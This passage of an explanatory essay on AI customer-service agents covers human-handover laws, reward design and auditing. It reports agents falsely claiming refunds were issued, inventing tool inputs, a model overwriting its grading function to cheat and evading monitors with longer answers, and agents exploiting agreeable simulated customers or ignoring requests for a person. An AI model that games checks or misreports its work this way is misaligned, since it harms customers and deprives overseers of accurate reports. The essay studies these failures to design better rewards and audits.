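This makes some bad answers unlawful whether or not the customer has asked for a person. But "repeatedly" and "unreasonably" leave a lot to judgement. An agent would probably break the law by sending the same help article four times to a customer with a missing refund, but surely not by misunderstanding her once and then correcting itself.

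If an automated system offers no route to a person, the city would presume that the business is breaking the rule, and the business would have to produce evidence to rebut that. A business can avoid the presumption by offering a single step, such as "Press 0" or "say agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait.

When no employee is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives:

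- the hours when people are on duty
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the answer

The New York rule is weaker than it sounds in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026), which reported that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot can't meet their request. According to Brinsa, a shop with a long queue could respond to a request for a person by giving an email address.

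| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| Technology covered | Chatbots and phone systems | Any system in which technology does substantially all the communicating |
| Reaching a person | 15 minutes or an appointment, in good faith | One step into a queue, or an alternative |
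| Useless answers | No rule | Deceptive if repeated and unreasonable |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution |

California's AB 1609 is better for a customer who asks for a person. New York's draft would do more for someone who keeps trying the chatbot, and it would cover small shops that AB 1609 does not.

The city calls its proposal the first of its kind in the country. California had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier, so the claim can be true only of New York's approach, which treats useless automated service as deception. Sundaram cites a count of more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states, but those that have passed mostly require disclosure or protect children. Samuel Levine, who heads the city department, wants other places to copy the New York rule.

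### The dispute over a right to a person

Business groups objected to AB 1609 mainly because of cost. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) called the five-minute version "vastly infeasible and onerous". In a milder May letter on the 15-minute version, CalChamber still predicted significant operating costs and an effect on the quality of service. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, accepted in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that people can struggle to reach a person, but argued that the time limits were too rigid.

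A fixed limit on waiting time is hardest to meet during a surge. Suppose the shop has ten employees and each request takes ten minutes, so they can handle 60 an hour. A delivery failure then makes 120 customers ask for a person within one hour. Someone who asks at the end of that hour waits another hour. Keeping that wait to 15 minutes would take 16 employees, and keeping it under five would take 19. The shop would have to pay the extra employees on ordinary days too, or find them at very short notice.

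By this arithmetic, relaxing the limit from five minutes to 15 helps only a little, but the appointment option helps far more. If demand falls to 45 requests an hour after the surge, the original ten employees need four hours to call back the 60 people still waiting. The final law resolves most of the objection about surges by letting the customer wait until the next business day.

AB 1609 lets automation try first, which addresses another argument against a right to reach a person. An AI agent can greet the customer and solve her problem before she asks for anyone, and it can keep working on it while she waits in the queue. But the shop can't make her accept another automated answer before letting her join the queue.

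In *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, presented it as a way to stop technology from trapping people. The bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff and so has an interest in their jobs. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots answer routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but warns that endless automated replies are especially harmful to people with urgent or sensitive problems. The Senate committee added that people who get past a chatbot often wait on hold for a very long time. This is the best argument for including some kind of time limit, because the right to reach a person is worth little if the queue barely moves.

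The critics also found real faults in the drafting. In June, CalChamber pointed out that the bill still defined "online customer service platform" after legislators had deleted the provision that used the term. The definition remains in the final law, though none of the law's duties use it. The Business Software Alliance objected in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) that the bill covered services sold to other businesses, which was not its purpose. The final law exempts channels intended solely for employees or for business-to-business communication. A software company that serves businesses and consumers through the same chat window could still have to comply for the consumers.

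### When the agent falsely says the refund was issued

Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer that her $120 refund has been issued when it hasn't. AB 1609 gives her a right to a person only once she asks for one, and she thinks she has no reason to ask. The only false statement the law specifically forbids is presenting a chatbot as human. An agent could therefore pass along every request for a person within a minute and still mislead customers who never make one.

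New York's draft does mention erroneous information, but a single false message about a refund may not count as repeated and unreasonable.

General laws against deception probably do cover it. AB 1609 doesn't relieve a business of its duties under any other law. New York City's proposal rests on its existing Consumer Protection Law, and the city has already acted on chatbots. In September, the department and two other city agencies declared that a business remains responsible for a deceptive statement even if a chatbot generated it. Brinsa notes that this declaration created no new legal standard. The city has also sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, over junk fees, false advertising and an allegedly misleading AI chatbot. The October proposal would go further and add to the rules that using a technology is no defence to any violation the department enforces.

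None of these is a court ruling about a refund that didn't exist. A company might argue that one wrong message is an honest mistake, not a deceptive practice. That argument would be much weaker if the company could have learned from its own records that its agent made false claims in one conversation in ten, the rate Advani found in simulated retail service.

Enforcing those laws is harder. The customer has to notice that the money never came, which may take weeks, and then complain to someone who can act. New York's draft would require businesses to compile yearly figures on their automated conversations, including how many were resolved without a transfer. But Brinsa points out that the required logs wouldn't show whether an employee later corrected a charge. A customer who believes a false message may also never reach an employee.

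The new rules could make false reassurance more attractive to a company that wants to hand few customers to human staff. Under AB 1609, the company can no longer safely hide the option to reach a person or ignore a request for one. It can still reduce requests by solving more problems, or by having its AI agent sound certain it has solved them even when it hasn't.

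## How to train an agent to end well

A legal right to speak to a person doesn't help customers who never ask to. Whether they get help depends largely on what the agent has learned to do when it can't solve their problem.

### What is known about Fin's training

Fin, which costs $0.99 per outcome, runs on a family of models called Apex. VentureBeat reported that Intercom started from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained it further on years of its own customer-service data. Part of this training was reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". One aim was to teach the model to recognize whether an issue is resolved or the customer is still frustrated.

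The company claims these results:

| Model | Compared with | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.1% of issues resolved, against 71.1% for each |
| Apex 1.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% resolved, against 69.6%, and 65% fewer hallucinations |
| Apex 2.0 | Apex 1.0 | 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations |
| Apex for Procedures | Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations |

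Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* adds that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%.

It matters whether the training reward treats a customer's silence like a "thanks", but VentureBeat, Intercom's announcement and Fin's own description of the models don't specify this. "Resolution outcomes" could mean confirmed resolutions only, both confirmed and assumed ones, or another model's verdict. Fin has a separate model that sorts customers' replies into positive, negative or no feedback, so the company could distinguish silence from thanks. The missing detail is no reason to think that the company trained Apex on silence.

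The later results are also somewhat reassuring, because a company can't raise its count of confirmed resolutions just by getting customers it hasn't helped to go quiet. It could still raise the count by giving customers false good news, but the drop in hallucinations is evidence against that. The figures don't cover customers who needed a person and didn't get one. Apex isn't solely responsible for those cases, because a separate model also decides when Fin should hand a customer over to a person.

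### A better reward

Any company that trains an agent on resolutions has to decide what the other endings are worth. If a handover earns nothing, closing nearly always pays better. A better reward might look like this:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Closes, and the problem is solved | 1 |
| Closes, the problem isn't solved, and no check detects it | 1 |
| Closes, the problem isn't solved, and a check detects it | −*L* |
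| Hands over for a good reason | *e* |

Nobody would choose the second row, but a training program can't withhold a reward for a failure it doesn't see.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer solves the problem and *d* the chance that a check detects a false closing. Closing is then worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d* − *dL*)

on average, which is the same as 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*(1 + *L*). It pays better than a handover when

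*p* > 1 − (1 − *e*) / (*d*(1 + *L*))

If a good handover earns 0.3 and a detected false closing costs 2, the thresholds are:

| Share of false closings detected | Closing pays better when the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0%, so always |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 100% | 77% |

In the example of the refund that needs a manager's approval, the agent has a 10% chance of settling the case alone. If 20% of false closures are detected, closing the conversation earns an average reward of 0.46, and the agent learns to keep the customer instead of handing her over. Raising detection to 30% lowers that average to 0.19, and the agent learns to hand her over.

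Improving detection works much better than raising the penalty, because real checks raise false alarms and a larger penalty makes each one more harmful. In the formula, only the product *d*(1 + *L*) matters, so a company with poor detection could compensate with a larger penalty. For example, 30% detection with *L* at 7 gives the same 71% threshold as 80% detection with *L* at 2. But if a check wrongly flags one good closing in ten and *L* is 7, an agent that is certain to succeed earns only 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 for a handover, so it would learn to hand over everything. With *L* at 2, the same agent earns 0.7.

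The threshold should also match the real costs. In the earlier example, a handover cost $6 and a wrong closing cost $40, so the agent should close only when its chance of success is above 85%. With 80% detection and no false alarms, this threshold requires an *L* of about 4.8.

### When a handover should earn something

Giving the same reward *e* for every handover causes two problems. The first is that the agent may stop practising. Suppose a new agent gets address changes right half the time, and the check detects 80% of its failures. Attempting one and closing the conversation earns −0.2 on average, while handing it over earns 0.3. The agent will learn to hand over every address change, although with practice it might have reached 95% accuracy and earned an average of 0.88 by closing.

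Rewarding only warranted handovers with *e* doesn't fully solve this, because a needless handover still earns zero, which is better than −0.2. The company can penalize needless handovers, or start with a small *L* and raise it as the agent improves. The two kinds of handover are easy to tell apart in training, where the designers know which requests the agent could have met, but in real conversations someone has to judge.

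The second problem arises when a customer asks for a person. An agent with a 95% chance of solving the problem would earn 0.88 by closing and 0.3 by handing over, so this reward would teach it to ignore the request. After a clear request for a person, closing without the customer's agreement should earn nothing, however well it turns out. Issuing a refund without the required manager's approval should also earn nothing. If the agent could still earn a reward after breaking these rules, it could learn to break them whenever it is confident of a good outcome.

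### Rewards from state checks

State checks are the obvious way to raise *d* for requests that leave a record. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reward for a model that Salesforce trained to run business agents. Each training conversation comes with a list of what the customer wants. Afterwards, a second model decides whether the agent resolved each item. It may count an item that depends on the customer's own data as resolved only when a successful tool call supports it. The reward is the share of items resolved.

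Under this scheme, an agent that issues the refund for the coat but forgets the address earns 0.5. An agent that announces the refund without calling the tool earns no credit for the refund.

Koa completed 87% of 97 simulated business tasks, compared with 79% for the model it started from. On τ²-bench it barely improved, from 68.6% to 69.3%. On a public test of tool use, the share of cases in which it correctly recognized that none of its tools fitted the request fell from 71.7% to 62.7% after the second stage of training. That is a bad sign for handovers, which often depend on the model recognizing that no tool fits. The team considers the trade-off favourable because Koa improved on the company's own kind of task.

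In most of Koa's training conversations, the second model also plays the customer and, where no real system exists, invents the tools' results. If it wrongly reports that a refund went through, it will probably also mark the refund as resolved. Checking the true state of the records avoids this. One of Koa's training environments does this, giving the agent a reward of 1 if the records end up exactly right and 0 otherwise.

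Koa also earns nothing for a conversation in which it makes the same tool call twice in a row. This rule stops pointless repetition, but as written it would also penalize an agent for sensibly retrying a refund tool that timed out once.

Some researchers reward each step as well as the outcome. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) did this on τ-bench's airline tasks and concluded that looking something up should earn no reward. That makes sense, because an agent rewarded for lookups could read the coat order ten times and still not issue the refund. The paper also recommends penalizing any change to the records that isn't in the reference solution. This discourages careless changes, but it can punish an agent for finding another valid solution.

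Answering a question about how to wash the coat leaves no change in the database to check. For tasks like this, *CM2* (2026) splits the desired behaviour in each turn into yes-or-no criteria tied to specific evidence. The shop's criteria might include whether the agent opened the care instructions and whether the temperature it gave matches them. A language model still has to judge each criterion, but these narrow questions are easier to answer correctly than "Was the customer helped?"

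### Rewards that depend on recontact

A company could also delay the reward for seven days and cancel it if the customer returns with the same problem. This would catch bad advice that no database records. It would also count customers who return by phone, if the company can match their calls to the earlier conversations.

Recontact's detection rate is the share of unhelped customers who come back. If 30% come back, the agent maximizes its reward by closing whenever its chance of success is above 22%, which is far too low a threshold for most requests. Recontact works better as a supplement to state checks. Suppose state checks detect 60% of false closings and 30% of the remaining customers come back. Together they detect 72%, and the threshold rises to 68%.

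The main danger is that the agent can raise its reward by discouraging people from returning. It earns the same reward when a customer gives up because she believes nobody will help her as when it solves her problem. Good conversations are also often counted as failures, because a customer may write again about a late parcel even though the agent did everything right.

Waiting a week to score each batch of conversations would also make Koa's training very slow, because it updates the model only once on each new batch. A company could instead train a second model to predict who will come back and use the predictions as the reward. The agent would then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so the company would have to keep comparing the predictions with who actually comes back.

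### Training on tasks that cannot be completed

An agent trained only on solvable requests has no reason to learn to recognise unsolvable ones. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in Qwen3-8B, a small model, using requests that lacked a necessary detail. The model identified the missing detail in its reasoning in 95% of cases, but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one example, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number to set up two-factor authentication, then called the tool with the number +1234567890.

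Lu and colleagues edited recorded conversations to create about 30,000 training examples of five kinds:

- the agent has everything it needs and should act
- it must ask the user for something first
- it must look something up first
- the necessary tool is missing, so it should decline
- the task is already finished, so it should stop

Where possible, they paired each example of the other four kinds with one in which acting was right. Before training, Qwen3-8B hallucinated tool use 59.8% of the time when it had no tools. Simple training on the original conversations raised that rate to 63.3%, while the same training on the edited examples lowered it to 55.6%. The model also completed more multi-turn tasks after training on the edited examples, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often.

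But including impossible tasks didn't always reduce hallucination. When Lu and colleagues trained on whole interactions and rewarded only the outcome, hallucination rose above its starting level at all three model sizes, even with the edited examples.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | Outcome reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
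| 14 | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

The increases are small, between 2 and 5 points, but consistent. This is some of the more direct evidence that rewarding outcomes can make an agent less likely to admit that it can't act, although the models are small and the test isn't about customer service.

The full method adds a second reward for each word fragment the agent writes. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the fragment's probability in the real situation and in its paired opposite, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two, limited to between −1 and 1. If the user hasn't given a phone number, "The phone number is missing" gets a positive score, while a made-up number gets a negative one because it fits the situation in which the user has supplied it. This gives the agent feedback on where its action departs from its reasoning, which a single score for the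 whole conversation can't provide. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model still hallucinated in more than half of the cases without tools.

Koa's designers also made some requests temporarily impossible by removing a tool just as the simulated customer needed it. The agent earns nothing if it changes the records prematurely. Otherwise, its score depends on whether it makes the right tool call once the tool is back. This rewards explaining a limitation in a way that keeps the request open, which is close to what a shop wants when its refund system is down for an hour.

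*Bench2Robust* deliberately left out any reward for stopping on impossible tasks because it might teach agents to stop too early. That worry is reasonable, since a flat *e* has the same effect. But without such a reward, an honest stop and a false claim score the same on an impossible task. Rewarding stops on impossible tasks and penalizing them on the tasks' solvable twins would address both problems.

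Another reason not to leave impossible tasks unrewarded is that a model may learn to exploit its reward faster when honest effort can't earn it anything more. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to write short texts under various rules, and secretly also rewarded it for using the word "silver". When the model could gradually improve at following the rules, it took 58 to 77 training steps before half its texts contained the word. It took 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, and 47 to 51 when they were so easy that the model had nothing left to learn.

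For a service agent, the equivalent of "silver" might be a reassuring phrase that the judge scores highly. Such a phrase can spread even if it starts out rare. In another run, the rewarded word appeared in 0.16% of texts at first and in nearly half of them after 100 steps. These were tiny models on artificial tasks, so the numbers won't transfer, but the mechanism probably applies more widely.

### Learning when not to act

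Researchers call the choice to stop, decline or ask instead of acting "abstention". According to *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper, *Agentic Abstention*, introduced the idea for agents and found that current agents often fail to recognize when they should stop.

An agent can appear good at abstention by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) prevents this by pairing each task the agent should do with one it shouldn't, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* did for retail requests. The agent gets credit for each of the 263 pairs only if it handles both tasks correctly, so guessing scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at knowing when to stop.

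Some agents abstained too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook the customer on the next one, they cancelled before discovering that there was no suitable seat. They told the customer this honestly, but the customer was left without a flight. A reward based only on the last message would count this as a good stop. Liu and colleagues therefore also check whether the agent made the irreversible change, and a training reward should too.

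Pairs like these can also be used for training, although Luo and colleagues used theirs to improve the harness, the program around the model, without changing the model. They had an AI system repeatedly revise the harness's instructions, tools, memory and control logic, and they created new pairs of tasks that targeted the agent's latest mistakes. They then tested the revised harness on 60 new pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna.

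| Version | Stopped when it should | Completed what it could | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Added instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| New tasks based only on the first mistakes | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

Simply telling the agent to abstain made it stop more often on both kinds of task, so it got fewer pairs right. HERA improved the results in both columns, though the simpler version in the third row got only two more of the 60 pairs right.

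The revised program also helped all 19 other models the researchers tried, by an average of 15.3 points on impossible tasks, but it roughly doubled the typical cost of using a model. It is useful to companies that buy their model from someone else and can't retrain it. Like Liu's completion check, though, it corrects the agent from the outside and doesn't remove any bad incentive in the model's training.

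### Paying separately for honest reports

A company can also have the agent write a second report, which the customer doesn't see, and base the reward for that report only on its accuracy. OpenAI published work on this idea, which it calls "confessions", in December 2025.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task and 0.5 for reporting the outcome accurately. If it fails to issue a refund and admits this in the report, it gets 0.5. If it lies and a state check catches the lie, it gets nothing. Success with an accurate report gets 1.5, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose.

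This works only if an admission never reduces the reward for the task. If the agent fails and no check detects it, the agent still receives the full reward of 1. If the company took that reward back whenever the agent confessed, the agent would learn to keep quiet in exactly the cases where the company most needs the information. The company can use the reports to fix customers' problems, but not to adjust the task rewards.

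The approach has a good chance of producing useful information, because models often seem to detect problems that they don't act on. Qwen3-8B detected the missing detail far more often than it requested it. But an accurate private report doesn't help a customer if the agent has just told her that her money is on its way. The shop therefore has to respond to each admission with a corrected message or a handover before the conversation closes.

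### Penalties, screening and faulty monitors

When a monitor catches an agent cheating during training, the company can subtract points (a penalty) or leave that attempt out of training (screening). Researchers compared the two on programming problems with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could cheat by overwriting the function that graded its code. It almost never did so at first, but after ordinary training it cheated 79% of the time.

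With a perfect monitor, cheating fell to about zero with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and the model's programming ability didn't suffer. With less accurate monitors, penalties generally suppressed cheating better than screening but did more damage to the model's programming ability, because they also punished honest solutions. One monitor, a language model, caught most of the cheating but was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its judgments still held cheating back, but when it was used for screening, cheating took over in two of three runs. The model became worse at programming in both cases.

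One failed run shows why a fairly good monitor may not be enough to deter cheating. A correct solution earned 3.5 points and an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. A detected cheat lost 3 points, which also left it with 0.5, but the monitor missed one cheat in ten. Cheating therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than an honest wrong answer. With a penalty of 4 points, the average would have been −0.1. Likewise, in customer service, a false closing must earn less on average than an honest stop or a warranted handover.

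The model also showed signs of learning to get around the monitors. In one run its answers grew much longer, and the language-model monitor was worse at judging long answers. Similarly, if a shop penalized closings flagged by a word-counting classifier like Advani's, the agent might stop writing "successfully" and make the same false claim in other words. State checks are much harder to evade this way because they don't depend on the agent's wording.

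All of these results come from coding tasks, with only three runs per method, and they varied a lot between runs. The arithmetic also applies to service agents, though the percentages would probably differ.

### Simulated customers who accept anything

Companies can't let an untrained agent practise on thousands of real customers, so another language model usually plays the customer. Language models tend to play agreeable customers. *OdysSim* (2026) found that some of the models most heavily trained as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the least realistic at playing users. In coding, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that when an agent did something unexpected, one simulated user mostly accepted it or told the agent to continue.

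Suppose the agent forgets the new address and writes "You're all set!", and the simulated customer answers "Great, thanks!" If the reward depends on the customer's reaction, the agent earns as much as it would have for doing both tasks, with less work. Because the customer never notices the missed task, closing early is always the best way for the agent to earn the reward.

A state check fixes that, but not the opposite flaw, a simulated customer who is too helpful. If she always replies "You forgot my address", the agent can close after the first task without penalty and wait for the reminder, so it never needs to learn to keep track of her requests. Many real customers would leave without reminding it.

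*ARGUS* (2026) measured how often such help occurs. With the standard simulated users it tested, 48% to 61% of the agents' successes came from conversations in which the user broke the rules for its role. Some users gave away key information too early, and others gave in completely when the agent struggled. A better simulator reduced this share to 34%. *ARGUS* warns that training on task success alone could teach agents to exploit these flaws.

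*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent's training rewards rose steadily while its real ability got worse, because it had learned the habits of one predictable simulated user. Making that user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

Making simulated customers more difficult can also fail to solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who revealed less, but those agents served reticent users no better than agents trained with forthcoming ones. One likely reason is that the simulated users withheld information the agent needed to earn any reward. If a customer never gives her new address, even a skilled agent can't update her record, and it learns nothing from failing.

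Difficult customers are therefore useful only if the agent is rewarded for reaching the best ending that was possible. If a customer won't give her address, the best ending is for the agent to stop and say honestly what is missing. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated customers in 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing their demands, refusing to clarify and asking for things that policy forbids. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, a negotiation can end in an "irresolvable impasse", where the agent can't offer a refund and the customer rejects every alternative. A company that trains on such conversations needs to decide in advance how they should end, and reward the agent for ending them that way.

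A good simulated customer for the shop would know what she wants but have no access to the records. She would believe the agent when it says her refund is on its way, as most real customers do. Sometimes she would leave without mentioning the forgotten address, and sometimes ask for a person and refuse to be talked out of it. Her satisfaction shouldn't decide the reward, because an agent can satisfy her with a false promise.

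## How to audit endings

A training reward or a simulated customer can be wrong without anyone noticing, so a company also has to check what happened to real customers. An auditor can use the company's records, later contacts from customers, a random sample of conversations and planted test cases.

The auditor should first write down what counts as a good ending, because an audit can confirm a figure without showing that customers got help. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) recalculated the US agency's monthly phone figures and found them accurate. The agency said it had served 68 million callers in a year, 65% more than the year before. But it counts callers as served if automation handled their calls, and the number of these calls had risen from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. The figure doesn't show how many of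 those callers got what they called for.

### Match each claim to the records

For every conversation that ended in the audit period, the auditor should:

1. List everything the customer asked for.
2. List separately everything the agent said it had done or would do.
3. Look up each item in the system of record, checking the order, the amount, the account and the time.
4. Look again once anything pending should have finished, for example ten days later for a refund.

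A language model can draft the two lists if a person checks some of them, but an ordinary database query should do the looking up. The customer with the coat might produce any of these results:

| What the agent said | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is issued | A $120 refund for the coat | Supported |
| The refund is issued | No refund | False success |
| Nothing about the address | The old address | Premature closure, if the agent could have changed it or handed it over |
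| It couldn't change the address | The old address | Honest stop, if that was true |
| Nothing | A cancelled order she never mentioned | Unrequested change |

The auditor shouldn't accept a tool's success message as proof. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical test in which a tool reports every change as carried out but is designed to change nothing. The grader counts that message as success, so the success rate measures only how often agents sent the right request. A shop that searched its logs for "refund: success" could make the same mistake. Its auditor should check the payment record instead, preferably through a different route from the one the agent uses.

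The auditor's queries can also return misleading results. *SilentProbe* (2026) examines services that return a plausible answer while ignoring a condition in the request. A search for refunds on one order might return refunds on all of the customer's orders, and the auditor could then mistake an old refund for the missing $120. Before relying on a query, the auditor should try it on a few orders whose true state is known, including one with no refund.

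### Link the customer's later contacts

The records can't show whether advice was good, but customers who got bad advice may come back. To find these customers, the auditor should match contacts by account and order number first, then by phone number and email address, and then decide whether each pair concerns the same problem. People should check some of the matches by hand, since a family may share a phone number and one person may use two email addresses.

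The search should include attempts that never became conversations, because a customer who calls back and gives up in the queue has still recontacted the company. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) reports that callers to the tax agency abandoned 7.6 million calls in 2024–25, and that the agency diverted another 8.6 million to automated services without offering the caller a person to speak to.

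The time window should start when the customer could first notice a failure. If the agent promises a refund within five working days, a seven-day window that starts with the chat gives the customer almost no time to notice that the money hasn't come, so the window should start on the day the refund is due. To choose the length, the auditor can count contacts about the same problem on each later day and end the window roughly where the count levels off, since later contacts are more likely to be about something new. The company should set this rule before comparing agents, and also report results for a longer window, such as 30 days, to show whether the length affects the comparison.

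Both silence and recontact can mislead. Suppose two agents each close 1,000 conversations and fail 100 customers:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelped customers who come back | 30 | 10 |
| Helped customers who come back anyway | 45 | 45 |
| Recontact rate | 7.5% | 5.5% |

Agent B looks better only because more of its unhelped customers have given up. Counting customers who don't return as successes would miss 70 of A's failures and 90 of B's, while counting every return as a failure would wrongly blame each agent for 45 good conversations. Recontact is therefore useful for finding conversations worth reading, but it is a poor basis for ranking agents.

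### Review a random sample

To estimate how many counted resolutions are false, the auditor should sample randomly from all of them, including those in which the customer left without replying. The vendor shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which conversations are in it. Reviewers should see the messages, the records and any later contacts, but not the vendor's verdict.

Two people should read at least some of the same conversations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently look for defects in 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. Nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so a single reader will probably miss some.

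Reviewers also need to check whether an answer was complete. The Canadian tax agency's reviewers rated every business-tax call in a sample as accurate and complete. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada re-examined their work, it judged 90% of the calls accurate but only 50% complete. These percentages are rough because the auditors checked only 51 reviews across three subjects. A forgotten address is the kind of omission that such reviewers would miss.

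The auditor should then contact the customers in the sample, especially the silent ones, and ask "What did you need, and is it done?" rather than "How satisfied were you?" Selecting people first and trying hard to reach them gives a fairer picture than an optional survey. The tax agency's reported satisfaction rate of 77% came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls. At the US Social Security Administration, 87% of respondents to a post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take the survey.

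Suppose the auditor reviews 400 counted resolutions and finds that 48 are false. The estimated rate is 48/400 = 12%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.032

so the interval is about 9% to 15%. If the shop counted 20,000 resolutions that month, between about 1,800 and 3,000 of them were false. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600.

This interval accounts only for sampling error. If the reviewers couldn't settle another 40 cases, for example because silent customers never answered the auditor, the rate in the sample could be from 12% to 22%. The audit should report those 40 cases as unknown rather than count them as successes.

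Once the audit finds a missing refund, someone should issue it. The Canadian auditors found that when the tax agency's reviewers identified wrong information, nobody corrected it with the caller.

### Correct a detector's count

A company can estimate the number of false resolutions from a sample of 400 conversations, but the sample will miss most of them. To find more, the company can run a detector, such as Advani's word-counting classifier, on every conversation. The detector misses some failures and flags some good conversations, so the share it flags is not the true rate.

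Suppose a detector flags 20% of counted resolutions. Its sensitivity, the share of false resolutions it flags, is 70%. Its specificity, the share of good ones it leaves alone, is 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of them. If the true rate of false resolutions is *π*, then:

0.7*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*) = 0.2

0.1 + 0.6*π* = 0.2

*π* = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17%

Among 1,000 conversations, about 167 would be false and 833 good. The detector would flag 117 of the false ones and 83 of the good ones, which makes 200. The general formula, for which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation, is:

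true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result depends heavily on the two accuracy figures, especially specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true rate when 20% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 17% |
| 60% | 90% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 14% |
| 70% | 95% | 23% |
| 70% | 85% | 9% |
| 70% | 80% | 0% |
| 70% | 75% | −11%, which is impossible |

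Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most of the conversations are good, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Near the original figures, a one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.4 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by about 0.3.

Auditors have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have labelled. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticizes the common practice of treating a test's accuracy as known. If the shop estimated sensitivity from 50 false resolutions and specificity from 100 good ones, the 95% interval around 17% would run from about 8% to 26%, even if it scanned an enormous number of conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates such an interval by randomly redrawing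 the data and both accuracy figures many times, applying the formula each time, and taking the middle 95% of the answers.

This interval is much wider than the one from reading 400 conversations, so the detector is more useful for finding individual failures and the random sample for estimating the rate.

The auditor can also combine the human labels with the detector's flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that starts from the human-labelled sample and adjusts for how it differs from the whole. If people found 12% false in the sample, and the detector flagged 18% of the sample but 20% of all conversations, the sample probably understates the rate slightly. The estimator adds a fraction of the two-point difference to the 12%, with the fraction chosen to reduce uncertainty. If the fraction is one half, the estimate is 13%.

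No formula can produce a reliable estimate from a detector that barely beats guessing. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 75%, a flagged share of 26% implies a true rate of 20%, while 27% implies 40%. A detector that flags nothing is even less informative. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but people confirmed 23 defects.

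The AI judge behind that gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a batch of 220 conversations, but Zhang and colleagues found that the gate never used the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. An auditor should therefore run a known false success through the whole system and check whether anyone receives an alert.

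A shop should also remeasure the detector's accuracy whenever it changes the agent's model or adds a new kind of request, since the old figures may no longer apply.

### Plant test cases

Some failures are too rare or too well hidden to show up in a sample. The auditor can look for them by posing as a customer, using test accounts and orders. Each test case should be paired with a similar one in which the opposite response is right, as in the paired tests described earlier.

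| Case | Example | The agent passes if it | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible request | She wants a new address on a packed parcel | Says it can't and offers the colleague who can stop the parcel | The parcel isn't packed yet |
| Two requests at once | She asks for the refund and mentions the new address in passing | Completes both, or says which one is still open | She mentions that she has moved but has already updated the order |
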